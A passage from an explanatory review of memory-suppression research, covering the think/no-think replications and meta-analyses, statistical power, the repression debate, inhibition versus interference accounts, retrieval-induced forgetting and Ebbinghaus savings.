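A meta-analysis cannot include experiments that nobody reported. One way around this is a registered report, in which researchers fix their design and analysis and a journal reviews the plan before they collect data. Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) carried one out in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, with experimenters in the Netherlands, Canada and Israel. They combined features that had worked well in several earlier experiments.

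Participants joined by video call from home and had to learn every word pair, such as *waffle* and *maple*, before going on. In the next phase, they saw one word from a pair. If it was green, they were to say its partner. If it was red (no-think), they were to block the partner from mind without thinking of anything else instead. Each of these words appeared twelve times. The study used twelve no-think pairs and twelve baseline pairs, more than twice as many per condition as in Oregon. The analysis included 150 people.

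With the original cues, people recalled 78.6% of no-think words and 79.1% of baseline words (effect size 0.03). With new cues, they recalled 72.8% and 73.9%, respectively (effect size 0.06). Wiechert and colleagues compared the hypothesis that suppression has no effect with the hypothesis that it causes forgetting. The data were about eight times as likely under the first hypothesis for the original-cue test, and about six times as likely for the new-cue test.

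Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025) then published a much larger meta-analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, with 500 effects from 120 studies. The team included Michael Anderson, who had invented the procedure, and Jonathan Fawcett, who had worked on the failed online replication. They found average effects of roughly 0.20 to 0.40. Recall of no-think items was about 6% lower than baseline with the original cues and 5 to 6% lower with new ones, and recognition was 2 to 4% lower. They described the evidence as compelling but found that results varied widely between studies.

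The next large laboratory experiment was largely inconclusive. In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) tested 80 people in Bochum, Germany, using only the original cues. On average, participants recalled 87% of no-think words and 89% of baseline words. The difference was just significant (p = 0.040), but a second analysis, of the kind Wiechert and colleagues used, favoured neither hypothesis. Without the nine people who had reported a mental or neurological disorder, the difference was about the same size but no longer significant.

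Wolsink and colleagues suspected that counting recalled words was too crude a measure, because someone might still recall a suppressed word but take longer to do so. Two earlier experiments, with 20 and 45 people and modified procedures, had found such a delay. Wolsink and colleagues used sound recordings to time the answers of 62 people. They found no significant delay for suppressed words, though people were faster to recall words they had practised saying. Recall times for suppressed words varied widely, so the study could have missed a small delay.

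### What an effect of this size means

An average effect of six per cent would mean that each person forgot about 0.72 extra words in an experiment like the online one, with twelve words per condition, and about 0.3 in the original design, with five. *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta* reports a typical positive result from a laboratory. People recalled 82.5% of no-think words and 87% of baseline words, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.042).

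An effect this small requires many participants. When everyone provides scores in both conditions, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average difference between a person's two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. At d = 0.4 the formula gives 49 people, and at d = 0.2 it gives 196. These values mark the ends of the range that Clark and colleagues reported.

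An experiment with 32 people has about a 60% chance of finding an effect of 0.4 and about a 20% chance of finding one of 0.2, so we should expect failures like those of 2006 even if the effect is real. Three such experiments in a row would all succeed, as the original ones did, a little over 20% of the time if the effect were 0.4 and less than 1% of the time if it were 0.2. These figures are rough, partly because Anderson and Green could combine two tests, but they suggest that the effect in Oregon was larger than the later average or that the first experiments succeeded by luck.

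The online replication's result is harder to explain by sample size. The difference between a person's two scores on the original-cue test had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, so a 6-point loss would have been an effect of about 0.3. With 150 people, the chance of detecting it would have been well above 90%. Wiechert and colleagues compared their result with an average of 0.36 from an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Clark (2021), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*. Their confidence intervals exclude that figure, with upper limits of 0.20 for the original cues and 0.24 for the new ones, but they only just reach the bottom of the range in the 2025 meta-analysis. The online experiment is good evidence against an average-sized effect under its own conditions, but weaker evidence against any effect.

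### Why the results differ

Wiechert and colleagues considered the online setting the only obvious difference between their experiment and earlier ones. Some participants may have felt uncomfortable with an experimenter watching their face and living room. But participants clearly paid attention to the words they had to say, because they later recalled 98% of them. They also rated the session favourably and rarely said a no-think word by mistake. Neither of these last two facts shows how well they kept the red words' partners out of mind.

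Another 39 people, or 18% of those who started, failed to learn all the pairs within 25 minutes and dropped out. Those who remained may have been better learners than usual, with firmer memories of the pairs. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Wessel's 2007 participants also had to learn every pair and still showed forgetting with the original cues.

Further tests have not resolved the question. Wessel, Lehmann and Wiechert (2024), in *Two replications of Wiechert et al.’s (2023) online Think/No-Think study*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates, and Niczyporuk lists their paper among the null results. But Herholz, in a master's thesis from the University of Groningen, says a laboratory replication of the online study did find significant forgetting. Even if both are right, separate studies can differ in many ways besides the setting. Herholz divided 108 students evenly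 between online and laboratory sessions. This is a better design, but it needs far more people. With 54 in each group, the study would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference between an effect of 0.3 in the laboratory and none online.

#### Following the instructions

Participants who expect a test have a reason to break the instructions by blocking the word only while the reminder is on the screen, then checking that they still know it. This would turn suppression into practice. Wolsink and colleagues cite evidence from a large sample that people who comply less with the instructions forget less. In their own experiment, 45 of the 80 participants said afterwards that they had expected a final test, but the same earlier research suggests that this expectation need not reduce forgetting.

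Poor compliance does not readily explain the online result. Wiechert and colleagues excluded fifteen people whose questionnaire answers suggested they had not followed the instructions. When they looked only at the 63 people who reported perfect compliance, the effects were still just 0.05 and 0.08. If compliance were the main problem, this group should have forgotten noticeably more, although people may not report lapses honestly.

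*Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) is a detailed guide to running the procedure, with training videos, computer code and questionnaires. Wolsink and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Zhao, Verschuere and Wiechert, *Can People Really Suppress Unwanted Thoughts?*, for the view that the effect depends on optimal test conditions. They draw several improvements from it, including breaks during the think/no-think phase, a questionnaire to check that people have understood the task, and screening for lack of sleep. The paper's title also mentions authorship effects, presumably differences in results depending on who runs the study.

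A delicate effect may reasonably need careful handling, but supporters can always find some missing precaution after an experiment fails. Wiechert and colleagues had already taken many of these precautions. They gave participants breaks, checked their understanding twice and trained experimenters until they knew every pair by heart. A list of conditions can credibly explain a failure only if researchers agree on it before they see the results. If forgetting does disappear when people are a little tired or badly briefed, it is unlikely to be common outside the laboratory.

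#### Blocking a thought or replacing it

The original instructions did not tell people how to keep a word out of mind. Later experimenters often asked for one of two strategies. In direct suppression, people stop the memory from coming to mind without replacing it with another thought. In thought substitution, they think of something else. For example, a person who sees *ordeal* might think of a courtroom instead of *roach*. Stramaccia and colleagues found considerably larger effects in healthy people given either instruction than in those left to find their own method.

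The choice of strategy may also affect how much forgetting each test shows. Clark and colleagues found that substitution produced more forgetting than other instructions with the original cues, but less with new ones. Wiechert and colleagues used direct suppression, which may have made them less likely to find forgetting with the original cues. It should have made them more likely to find it with new cues, but they found none there either. In Bochum, half the participants used each strategy, and the amount of forgetting did not differ between the two groups. The substitution group had to make up their own substitutes, whereas in some earlier experiments people had learned substitutes beforehand, which might create stronger competition.

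#### Results that stay in the drawer

Publication bias could make even a large meta-analysis misleading, because journals and researchers tend to prefer positive results. Wessel's unpublished experiments are direct evidence that some negative results went unpublished. Wessel and colleagues also mention four studies by Barnier's team that failed to find the effect with autobiographical memories and apparently never appeared as an article. However, Niczyporuk reports that most tests for publication bias in the 2025 meta-analysis found none. These tests look for signs such as unusually large effects in small studies, and they can miss bias, especially when studies differ as much as these do.

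Wiechert and colleagues point to research on other psychological effects in which meta-analyses gave estimates that were, on average, about three times as large as those from registered replications. If that ratio applied here, the true effect would be about 0.1, and an experiment would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nobody knows whether the ratio applies, but the possibility explains why adding more small studies to the average is unlikely to persuade the sceptics.

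Suppression probably causes some forgetting when experimenters test people with the original cues. The pooled evidence is large, and even Wessel's unpublished experiments tend in the same direction. But the effect is small, and no one can yet reliably predict when it will appear. Forgetting with new cues is less certain, because Clark and colleagues' average of 5 to 6% is far above the loss of about 1 point in both Wessel's samples and the online replication. A registered experiment with several hundred people, run in many laboratories with a procedure both sides had approved, would be more useful than another meta-analysis.

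Niczyporuk describes studies in which areas at the front of the brain became more active during suppression while activity fell in the hippocampus, a region that helps people retrieve memories. The size of these changes predicted how much people later forgot. This makes it more plausible that people are actively stopping retrieval and not just letting their attention wander. But *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a recent review, cautions against treating these findings as proof that a single causal pathway explains all suppression-induced forgetting. Brain scans also cannot show how often the forgetting occurs.

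### Is this repression?

Freud proposed that people can forget unwanted memories by pushing them into the unconscious. Anderson and Green presented their experiments as a test of a deliberate form of this process and concluded that ordinary mental control "may provide a viable model for repression". That same year, the psychologist Martin Conway welcomed the procedure as "an unambiguous model for exploring memory repression in the laboratory".

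Anderson and Green started from the fact that people can stop habitual actions, such as reaching out to catch a falling cactus. If people can use the same kind of control to stop a memory from coming to mind, and doing so makes the memory harder to recall later, then someone surrounded by reminders might gradually lose access to a painful event. This would explain the odd claim in some clinical reports that people are more likely to forget a trauma when they keep encountering reminders of it. Anderson and Green added that turning to other thoughts might become a habit, so that the person would eventually suppress the memory without meaning to.

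The experiments test only the middle part of this argument, that deliberate suppression makes recall worse. The 2001 results suggested that more suppression makes it worse still. They do not show that suppression becomes automatic, which matters because Freudian repression, as Wessel and colleagues describe it, works unconsciously. Some psychologists have widened the term to include deliberate avoidance. This makes repression much easier to study, but evidence for repression in the wider sense does not show that the unconscious kind occurs. Kihlstrom objected in 2002 that the laboratory task did not fit the theory it was supposed to model.

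Another difficulty is that people forget far less in these experiments than in the cases debated in the 1990s, where people were said to have lost all memory of severe childhood abuse, sometimes for decades. In Wessel's four samples, people who saw the original cues still recalled between 75% and 91% of the words they had suppressed most. A victim of abuse might forget more, because sixteen suppressions take about a minute and the victim may have years of practice. Clark and colleagues did find that more repetitions led to more forgetting when people saw the original cues. However, the experiments cover a narrow range of repetitions and usually test memory within the same session, so they give no reason to expect that further suppression would erase a memory completely or that the forgetting would last for years.

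Critics also point out that a word such as *roach* is not a traumatic memory, but this objection has become weaker. *Observing the suppression of individual aversive memories from conscious awareness* reports that forty people who had suppressed unpleasant scenes later identified fewer of them and gave fewer details, although their memory of the gist did not fall significantly. Clark and colleagues found larger effects for autobiographical memories and worries about the future than for words or pictures. In Bochum, by contrast, Wolsink and colleagues found no significant forgetting of either neutral words or negative ones such as *death* when they analysed the two separately, perhaps because each condition had at most five of each. Memories of unpleasant pictures are also still very different from memories of violence that a person has suffered.

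The effect also varies between people. Stramaccia and colleagues found an effect of just 0.05 in depressed people and −0.21 in more anxious people, who tended to remember what they had suppressed slightly better than baseline. The people with the strongest reasons to push memories away may therefore be among the least able to do so. People with a repressive coping style, who habitually turn away from threatening thoughts, showed an effect of 0.42, which fits the repression account better. But this may mean some people are unusually good at deliberate suppression, which does not require an unconscious process.

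Freud's theory also holds that the repressed memory continues to cause symptoms, and some therapists believe that they can help patients recover it. Think/no-think experiments do not test either idea, although indirect tests can check whether a suppressed item still influences people's responses. Wessel and colleagues cite reviews from 1990 and 2019 that found no good evidence for repression in this sense, but Wiechert and colleagues note that belief in repressed memories has persisted. Forgetting one more word than usual after a minute of deliberate effort does not support the claim that a patient has unknowingly repressed memories of years of abuse, or that a memory which surfaces in therapy is accurate.

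## Inhibition, interference or a weakened link

Someone who has suppressed *roach* sixteen times may later fail to recall it when she sees *ordeal*. This could be interference, where she has learned to do something else whenever she sees *ordeal* and the new habit gets in the way. It could be association weakening, where the link between the two words has lost strength. Or it could be retrieval inhibition, where a control process has made the memory of *roach* itself harder to retrieve.

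Anderson and Green favoured inhibition because of their new-cue test, on which people saw "insect r___" instead of *ordeal*. Their argument has three steps:

1. Interference and association weakening affect only the route from the trained cue to the target, so they should do no harm when a different cue leads to the target.
2. After suppression, people also recall the target less well from a new cue.
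3. Suppression has therefore inhibited the memory of the target itself.

Critics have attacked both of the premises, and the conclusion could fail even if people really do forget with new cues.

### The older dispute over "unlearning"

Interference and association weakening were rival explanations of forgetting long before the think/no-think procedure existed. Psychologists had known since 1900 that learning a second list can make people forget a first. In the 1930s John McGeoch explained this by proposing that both memories survive but compete, and that people recall the stronger one when given a cue the two share.

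Melton and Irwin (1940) doubted that competition alone could explain the forgetting. They had people learn a list of nonsense syllables, practise a second list for a varying number of trials, and then relearn the first. Up to a point, more practice on the second list meant more forgetting of the first. But after much more practice, people seldom gave second-list syllables by mistake, although they still forgot much of the first list. If competition caused all the forgetting, these mistakes should have stayed common. Melton and Irwin called the unexplained part "factor X" and suggested that it was unlearning. In their account, first-list syllables came to mind during second-list practice, turned out to be wrong, and so lost strength, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

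Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to remove competition between responses from the test. People learned two responses to each cue, one after the other, and then had plenty of time to write down both, so they didn't have to choose between them. The more they had practised the second response, the less often they could produce the first. After twenty practice trials on the second responses, they could give only about half of the first ones. Barnes and Underwood took this as evidence that the links between the cues and the first responses had weakened.

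Ten years later, Postman and Stark (1969) let people pick the right response from several alternatives. Most of the loss disappeared, except when the second list paired the same cues and responses differently. The links were apparently still there, and people had mainly lost the ability to produce the first list's responses. Postman and his colleagues proposed that learners suppress a whole set of responses when they move on to another. "Unlearning" began as a name for weakened links, but within thirty years much of the evidence for it pointed more to a failure of access.

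### A rival that blocks every cue

Anderson and Green's argument assumes that a new cue avoids interference. Tomlinson, Huber and colleagues (2009), in *An interference account of cue-independent forgetting in the no-think paradigm*, showed how this assumption could be false. They used an established model of memory that divides recall into two stages. In sampling, a cue leads to a stored memory. In recovery, the person fills in its details, such as the word itself. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue has sampled the memory but not recovered it. The chance of recall is

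p(recall) = p(sample) × p(recover given sample).

The chance of sampling the target depends on its strength relative to its rivals:

p(sample) = S / (S + rivals + 1).

S is the strength of the link between cue and target, "rivals" is the total strength of any other links to the same cue that the person learned during the experiment, and 1 stands for the links the cue already had.

Suppose the target has a strength of 10 and no rivals. The chance of sampling it is 10/11, or 0.91. If the person then learns a new response of strength 3 to the same cue, the chance falls to 10/14, or 0.71. For a target of strength 3, the same rival reduces the chance more, from 0.75 to 0.43. This is ordinary interference, as in the experiments with two lists, and a new cue would avoid it because the rival has no link to that cue.

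For suppression, Tomlinson and colleagues instead placed the rival in the recovery stage, where the same kind of ratio applies. Suppose a person has learned *plane* with *doctor* and must now keep *doctor* out of mind. Seeing *plane* sometimes still brings up a partial memory of *doctor*. The person sits quietly instead of completing it, and so learns to connect the partial memory with sitting quietly. If *nurse* later leads to the same partial memory, this learned response interferes with recovering *doctor*. They set the rivals in the sampling stage to zero because they assumed that people who are asked for the original words again can disregard the direct link between *plane* and sitting quietly.

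In the model, even a weak rival can cause forgetting without any inhibition of the target. When Tomlinson and colleagues fitted the model to their own data, weakly learned targets had a strength of 5.9 and the rival a strength of 1.0. The rival lowers the chance of recovering the word from 5.9/6.9, or 0.86, to 5.9/7.9, or 0.75. A new cue, which the person never saw during suppression, has about a 0.55 chance of leading to the target with or without the rival, so predicted recall with that cue drops from 47% to 41%.

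The model also fits Anderson and Green's finding that silent recall did not cause forgetting, since people who recalled the word silently completed the recovery and learned no rival. It implies that forgetting depends on how well people know a pair. A very weak memory rarely comes to mind during suppression, so it acquires no rival, while a very strong one is easily recalled despite its rival. An experiment with pairs at either extreme might therefore find no forgetting.

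### Pressing a key

If sitting quietly can interfere with recall, any other response should too. Tomlinson and colleagues tested this on 84 undergraduates, who learned some word pairs until they had recalled them once (weak pairs) and others until they had recalled them three times (strong pairs). Next, the students said the partners of some words and suppressed the partners of others. For a third set, they pressed the Enter key as fast as they could, without being told to suppress anything. They then took an original-cue test, a new-cue test and a recognition test, in that order. In the recognition test, they chose between the target and another word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

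| Test | Pairs | Baseline | No-think | Press Enter | Practised recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | Strong | 86 | 83 | 82 | 96 |
| Original cue | Weak | 73 | 60 | 62 | 95 |
| New cue | Strong | 50 | 48 | 45 | 49 |
| New cue | Weak | 54 | 44 | 49 | 50 |
| Recognition | Strong | 94 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Recognition | Weak | 94 | 92 | 93 | 96 |

Pressing a key caused about as much forgetting as suppression, with no significant difference on any test. Recall in the two conditions combined fell below baseline with both original and new cues. With the original cues, students forgot more of the weak pairs than of the strong ones, as the model predicts. Recognition did not fall significantly below baseline. This also fits the model, because a person who sees the word *doctor* does not need to recover it.

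The recognition scores were so high that they could have hidden a small loss. Tomlinson and colleagues replied that the test was sensitive enough to detect small differences, because it showed a significant advantage for words the students had practised recalling. The model's predictions were mostly within a few percentage points of the results, but a formal test of fit rejected it. It predicted that students who had pressed Enter would recall 41% of the weak targets from new cues, and they recalled 49%. Tomlinson and colleagues claimed that forgetting with new cues no longer proves inhibition, not that they had refuted it.

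Inhibition theorists objected to the way students had learned when to press the key. Nothing on the screen showed which task went with which word, so students had to learn this by trial and error over 19 rounds and were still only 84% accurate at the end. Someone who had learned to answer *plane* with *doctor* might have had to stop herself from doing so before she could press Enter, and the key-press condition would then have included some suppression. The new-cue test also always came second, so the earlier test could have affected it.

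In 2023 these critics reported two experiments in Rotterdam, each with 80 students. Half the students suppressed words and half pressed the space bar. When they had to discover their task by trial and error, both groups forgot, even when tested with new cues. When the word's colour showed them what to do, only the suppression group forgot. Across both experiments, students who took the new-cue test first showed reliable forgetting after suppression but not after pressing the bar.

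These results count strongly against the idea that any simple action in response to a reminder causes forgetting. They count less strongly against the two-stage model, which requires the target to come to mind before the rival response can attach to it. A student who sees red letters can press the space bar at once, perhaps before the partner comes to mind, whereas a student told to suppress has to attend to the word for three seconds. The difference between the groups on the new-cue test was also only just significant (p = 0.043). Asking students after each press whether the partner had come to mind would test the model better.

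### Two trained cues for one word

Another objection is that people may not rely on the new cue alone. A person who sees "insect r___" might think back to *ordeal* and use it to find *roach*. Interference or a weakened link could then impair recall on both tests. In a 2009 study by Camp and colleagues, people did better with supposedly independent cues when they had memorised the original cues well, which gives this objection some support.

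Wang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Cue-independent forgetting by intentional suppression*, tested the objection on 31 people at Peking University. Participants learned two cues for each target, such as *wisdom* and *gardener* for *earring*, and had to reach about 92% accuracy with both sets of cues. They then trained for twelve rounds with one cue for each of sixteen targets. For eight of these targets, they learned to pair the cue with a new word, such as *wisdom* with *skating*. For the other eight, they looked at the cue for eight seconds and kept the target out of mind, without thinking of anything else instead. Another eight targets served as the baseline.

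Learning a new partner reduced recall from the trained cue only, whereas suppression reduced recall from both cues. If people had secretly been using *wisdom* to get from *gardener* to *earring*, learning *skating* should also have reduced recall on both tests. This is good evidence for Anderson and Green's assumption that a rival attached to one cue does not impair recall from other cues. However, the experiment was small, and the crucial difference between the two patterns barely reached significance (p = 0.048).

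It also does not rule out interference from a competing response linked to the target. Wang and colleagues told people to begin suppressing only after they felt an impulse to retrieve the word. In the two-stage model, this is when the partial memory would become linked to a different response. People who learned *skating* received the new word directly and had no reason to retrieve *earring* first. The model could therefore predict the same results as inhibition.

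In a 2012 study of thought substitution, Benoit and Anderson found that people who repeatedly recalled a substitute word later forgot the original, even when given new cues. This could mean that interference spreads beyond the trained cue, but Wang and colleagues argued that recalling the substitute had itself inhibited the original. They may be right, but their explanation makes the inhibition account harder to refute. Its supporters can cite intact recall with other cues as evidence that interference is limited to the trained cue, and then attribute any exception to inhibition.

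### Whether suppression reaches beyond the trained cue

The evidence that people forget with new cues is weaker than the argument requires. Clark and colleagues found such forgetting in their meta-analysis, but Wiechert and colleagues did not in their online replication. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, based on 82 studies, Clark and colleagues found more forgetting with original cues than with new ones. Niczyporuk also considers the new-cue effect less robust and notes that a weaker link between cue and target could explain forgetting with the original cue.

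The effect may also appear only in some people. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* reports two experiments that compared people who had been through more trauma with those who had been through less. When tested with new cues after sixteen suppressions, the group with more trauma recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words, 73% against 78% in one experiment and 50% against 59% in the other. The group with less trauma showed no loss in either experiment, and in one of them recalled 80% of the suppressed words against 74% of the baseline words. With the original cues, both groups recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words in both experiments. Splitting people into groups makes the estimates less precise, but an average across everyone may mislead if the effect differs between groups.

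If new-cue forgetting is real but smaller than forgetting with the original cues, inhibition could explain part of the loss, and a weakened link or ordinary interference could explain the rest. If new-cue forgetting doesn't exist, inhibition isn't needed to explain the results of these recall tests. Niczyporuk mentions a registered replication, now under way at several sites, that could help decide between these possibilities.

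Recognition tests are another way to check, because the target itself is the cue. The two-stage model predicts no loss on these tests, whereas some loss would be expected if the target were inhibited. *Intentional Suppression Can Lead to a Reduction of Memory Strength* describes an experiment in which people were worse at telling suppressed words from new ones, and slower even when they recognised the suppressed words correctly. Clark and colleagues also found a small average loss on recognition tests, which Tomlinson and colleagues could have missed. These results favour inhibition only modestly, because suppression studies have used recognition much less often than recall.

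Niczyporuk also describes the amnesic shadow, an effect that neither a rival response nor a weakened link would predict. When people see an unrelated item shortly before or after they suppress a memory, they later recall that item less well too. The item was never paired with the cue, so its poorer recall suggests that suppression disrupts memory more generally. This supports an active control process but fits less well with the claim that the process inhibits only *roach*.

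### Forgetting caused by remembering

Researchers have the same dispute about retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall. People in these experiments are not trying to forget anything. In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) had 36 students study six words from each of eight categories, such as fruit. The students then practised recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, with hints like "Fruit Or___" for *orange*. Twenty minutes later, they saw the category names and tried to recall all the words.

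They recalled 73.6% of the practised words and 48.4% of the words from categories they had not practised at all. But they recalled only 37.5% of the unpractised words from the practised categories, such as *banana*. Recalling *orange* had apparently made *banana* harder to recall.

One simple explanation is interference, in which practice strengthens *orange* so that it comes to mind whenever the person looks for another fruit. However, the ratio rule behind that explanation predicts that rare examples of a category should lose at least as large a share of their recall as common ones. Anderson and colleagues found that common examples lost a larger share, with recall falling from 56.0% to 40.3%, while recall of rare ones fell only from 41.0% to 34.7%. Inhibition would explain this, because common examples are more likely to intrude while a person is searching for *orange*, and so to need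 suppressing. The Enter-key experiment found larger losses for weak pairs, but the two results don't directly conflict, because strength in that experiment depended on how long students had practised a pair and not on how typical the word was of its category.

*Forgetting and cognitive inhibition* (Bäuml, Abel and Kliegl, 2020) reviews further evidence for inhibition. After practising recalling *orange*, people have trouble recalling *banana* even when given a new cue such as "yellow b___", and they also recognise it less well. Simply rereading "fruit orange" usually strengthens *orange* without making *banana* harder to recall. In one experiment, a demanding second task during practice removed the forgetting of *banana*, although practice still improved recall of *orange*. If a stronger *orange* were the whole cause, *banana* should still have been harder to recall.

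#### A return to the wrong setting

Jonker, Seli and MacLeod (2013), in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, explain the effect without inhibition or competition. They propose that starting to recall words changes a person's mental context, so that study and practice become separate contexts in memory. At the test, the word *fruit* brings back the practice context, because that is where the person last dealt with fruit. *Banana* did not appear there, so it is harder to recall. The name of an unpractised category brings back the study context, where all of its words appeared. The account resembles the context-change explanation of list-method forgetting, except that recall causes the change.

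Jonker and colleagues tested this by showing film clips of different places, such as a park during study and a windmill during practice. When they showed the study clips again at the test, the forgetting disappeared. They also found that rereading alone caused forgetting when they changed people's mental context between study and rereading. Inhibition does not explain either result, since seeing the clips again should not undo inhibition and rereading should not cause it.

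Bäuml and colleagues answer that context cannot explain forgetting with new cues. "Yellow b___" did not appear in the practice phase, so it should not bring that phase back to mind. But Jonker and colleagues had also found in 2012 that some new information given at the test removes the forgetting. People practised recalling one subgroup of a category, such as pet birds, and forgot birds from another, such as birds of prey. When they were given the subgroup names as cues, the forgetting disappeared. A memory that is hard to recall with any cue should have stayed hard to recall with the subgroup names.

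Neither inhibition nor competition can explain every result, and Bäuml and colleagues describe a compromise in which both contribute and the type of test determines which matters more. For example, some demanding forms of rereading cause forgetting on recall tests but not on recognition tests, whereas practice in recalling words causes it on both. Competition could account for the losses that appear only in recall, and inhibition for those that also appear in recognition. Both mechanisms may also contribute to suppression. Experimenters have looked for a single mechanism there, but different instructions could easily trigger different ones.

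### What remains in memory

On the interference account, the memory of *roach* is intact. In the two-stage model, its link to the original cue even becomes slightly stronger, because the cue keeps bringing it to mind during suppression. Recall fails because the person has learned a rival response, so removing or bypassing that response should restore recall. On the context-change account, the memory is also intact, and returning to the old mental setting should help the person recall it.

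Association weakening is harder to classify. People knew the word *roach* beforehand and still know it afterwards. In the experiment, they learned that *roach* goes with *ordeal*. If that link has only weakened, a little practice should restore it. If the link is gone, that is storage loss for the pairing, even though the person can still answer "insect r___" with *roach*. Remembering the target therefore does not guarantee that she has kept everything she learned about it.

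Inhibition theorists use "inhibition" to mean different things in different procedures. In the list method, according to Bäuml and colleagues, inhibition blocks access to the whole study episode but leaves memories of the individual words intact. In think/no-think and retrieval-induced forgetting, it acts on the memory of the item, so every cue should work less well. The memory could be intact but blocked, and recoverable under the right conditions, or it could be weaker, with some of its detail permanently lost. The recall tests in these experiments cannot distinguish a lasting block from partial loss, because both lead to fewer correct answers from every cue.

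## Signs that forgotten material is still stored

When people cannot recall a word from any cue, other tests may still show that they have stored it. A recognition test can do this, but it shows people the word, so they can learn it again during the test. Several other tests have the same drawback. The best evidence of storage comes from tests that supply none of the missing material, or on which people do much better than they would with material they had never studied.

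### Faster relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), introduced savings as a measure of memory. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned them again. Savings after a time *t* are

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L

where L is the number of repetitions the person needed at first and L_t is the number needed to relearn the list. Suppose a student needs 20 repetitions to learn a list and 12 to relearn it a week later. Her savings are (20 − 12)/20, or 0.4, even if she could not recall a single syllable before she started again. Savings of 1 mean that she still knew the whole list, and savings of 0 mean that relearning took as long as learning.

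*Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) proves mathematically that savings do not depend on how strongly a person first encoded the list or how long that took. This makes the measure useful for comparing easy material with hard. It still needs a control, because people get better at learning lists in general. If our student now needs only 12 repetitions for a new list, her savings of 0.4 come from practice and not from memory of the old list. Positive savings also don't show what survived, which might be the syllables or just a trick for memorising them. The same formula works for a language model if L counts training steps.

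Geiselman and Bagheri (1985), in *Repetition effects in directed forgetting*, used the item method with 21 students. The students saw 36 four-letter nouns, each followed by either an instruction to forget it or a blank slide, which meant they should remember it. When asked to recall every word, they recalled 58% of the remember words and 10% of the forget words. They then studied most of the list again, this time trying to remember every word they saw. On a second test, they recalled 45% of the forget words they had missed the first time, but only 28% of the remember words they had missed.

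Geiselman and Bagheri concluded that the second showing had released the forget words from inhibition. But the missed remember words might have been the hard ones, since students had already tried to learn them and failed. Students might also have concentrated on the forget words the second time. Further experiments addressed these objections. In one, students had only counted the letters of the comparison words, so they had not yet tried to learn them. In two others, separate groups restudied the two kinds of word, so students could not concentrate on one kind and neglect the other. The table gives the percentage of initially missed words that students recalled after the second showing.

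| Students | Comparison words | Forget words | Comparison words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Remember words, in the same list | 45 | 28 |
| 18 | Words whose letters students had counted | 49 | 30 |
| 40 | Remember words, restudied by a separate group | 51 | 34 |
| 40 | Ten missed remember words each, restudied by a separate group | 70 | 56 |

The larger gain for forget words is consistent, but it is weak evidence of savings. The usual explanation of the item method is that people never properly learn the words they are told to forget, so the second showing may have been their first real attempt. Measuring savings would require comparing these students with people who had never seen the words. Geiselman and Bagheri made a similar comparison for another purpose. They showed 21 new students the words that the original students had missed. The new students saw the words once and recalled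 40% of the forget words, while the original students had seen them twice and recalled 45%. The new students' shorter lists made their task easier, but the comparison gives little sign that the first showing had helped.

In *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, Bjork and Bjork (1996) cite experiments from 1985 as evidence that the list method leaves memories at full strength. They also warn that the list and item methods may work through quite different processes.

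*Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm, Bjork and Bjork, 2008) reports a larger relearning experiment, in which 240 students studied 48 words from eight categories. The students then practised half of the categories by trying to think of new examples. This made the studied words in those categories harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. Some students next saw half of the studied words again for one second each. Without this last showing, students recalled 31% of the words from the practised categories and 36% of the words from the others. With it, they recalled 45% and 42%, respectively.

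The words that had become harder to recall thus gained 14 percentage points, against 6 for the others. This fits the theory of disuse, which predicts that people gain more from restudying an item when its retrieval strength is low. The difference in gains was statistically significant, but their final lead of 3 points was not (p = 0.07). If the forgetting had destroyed some memories, a single brief showing should have restored only some of them and left those categories slightly behind. However, the forgetting had lowered recall by only 5 points, so most of the words that students recalled after restudy had probably never been forgotten. The averages don't show what happened to the few that had been forgotten.

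In *On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm, Bjork and Bjork, 2012), students who saw the words again between rounds of practice showed no forgetting. Other researchers later reported that restudy did not remove the forgetting, which would suggest that the forgetting involves more than a temporary loss of access. *Relearning can eliminate the effect of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Soares, 2022) reports two experiments showing that restudy could remove it even after three rounds of practice. Given the conflicting results, restudy may not always do so.

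### Seeing part of the list again

Researchers can show people a few words from a forgotten list to see whether they then remember the rest. Bjork, Bjork and Glenberg tried a version of this in 1973, described in Bjork and Bjork's 1996 article. Students studied sixteen words, saw a cue to forget or remember them, and then studied sixteen more. The students knew what the cues meant. The experimenters measured how well students recalled the second list and, as promised, did not test the words students had been told to forget.

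After a cue to forget the first list, students recalled the second list about as well as when there had been no first list, even if they did some arithmetic before the test. But the result changed when they first took a recognition test, in which they circled the word from the second list in each of eight pairs. In four pairs, the other word came from the forgotten list. After this test, the first list interfered again, and students recalled the second list no better than they did after a cue to remember the first.

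Bjork and Bjork ran two experiments to find out why. In one, with 18 students, the interference returned after a recognition test whose wrong answers included four forgotten words, but not after a test whose wrong answers were all new words. In the other, with 48 students, they put three forgotten words into a puzzle where students filled in missing letters, and the interference did not return. Bjork and Bjork concluded that the interference returns only if people see some of the forgotten words again while thinking back to when they learned them.

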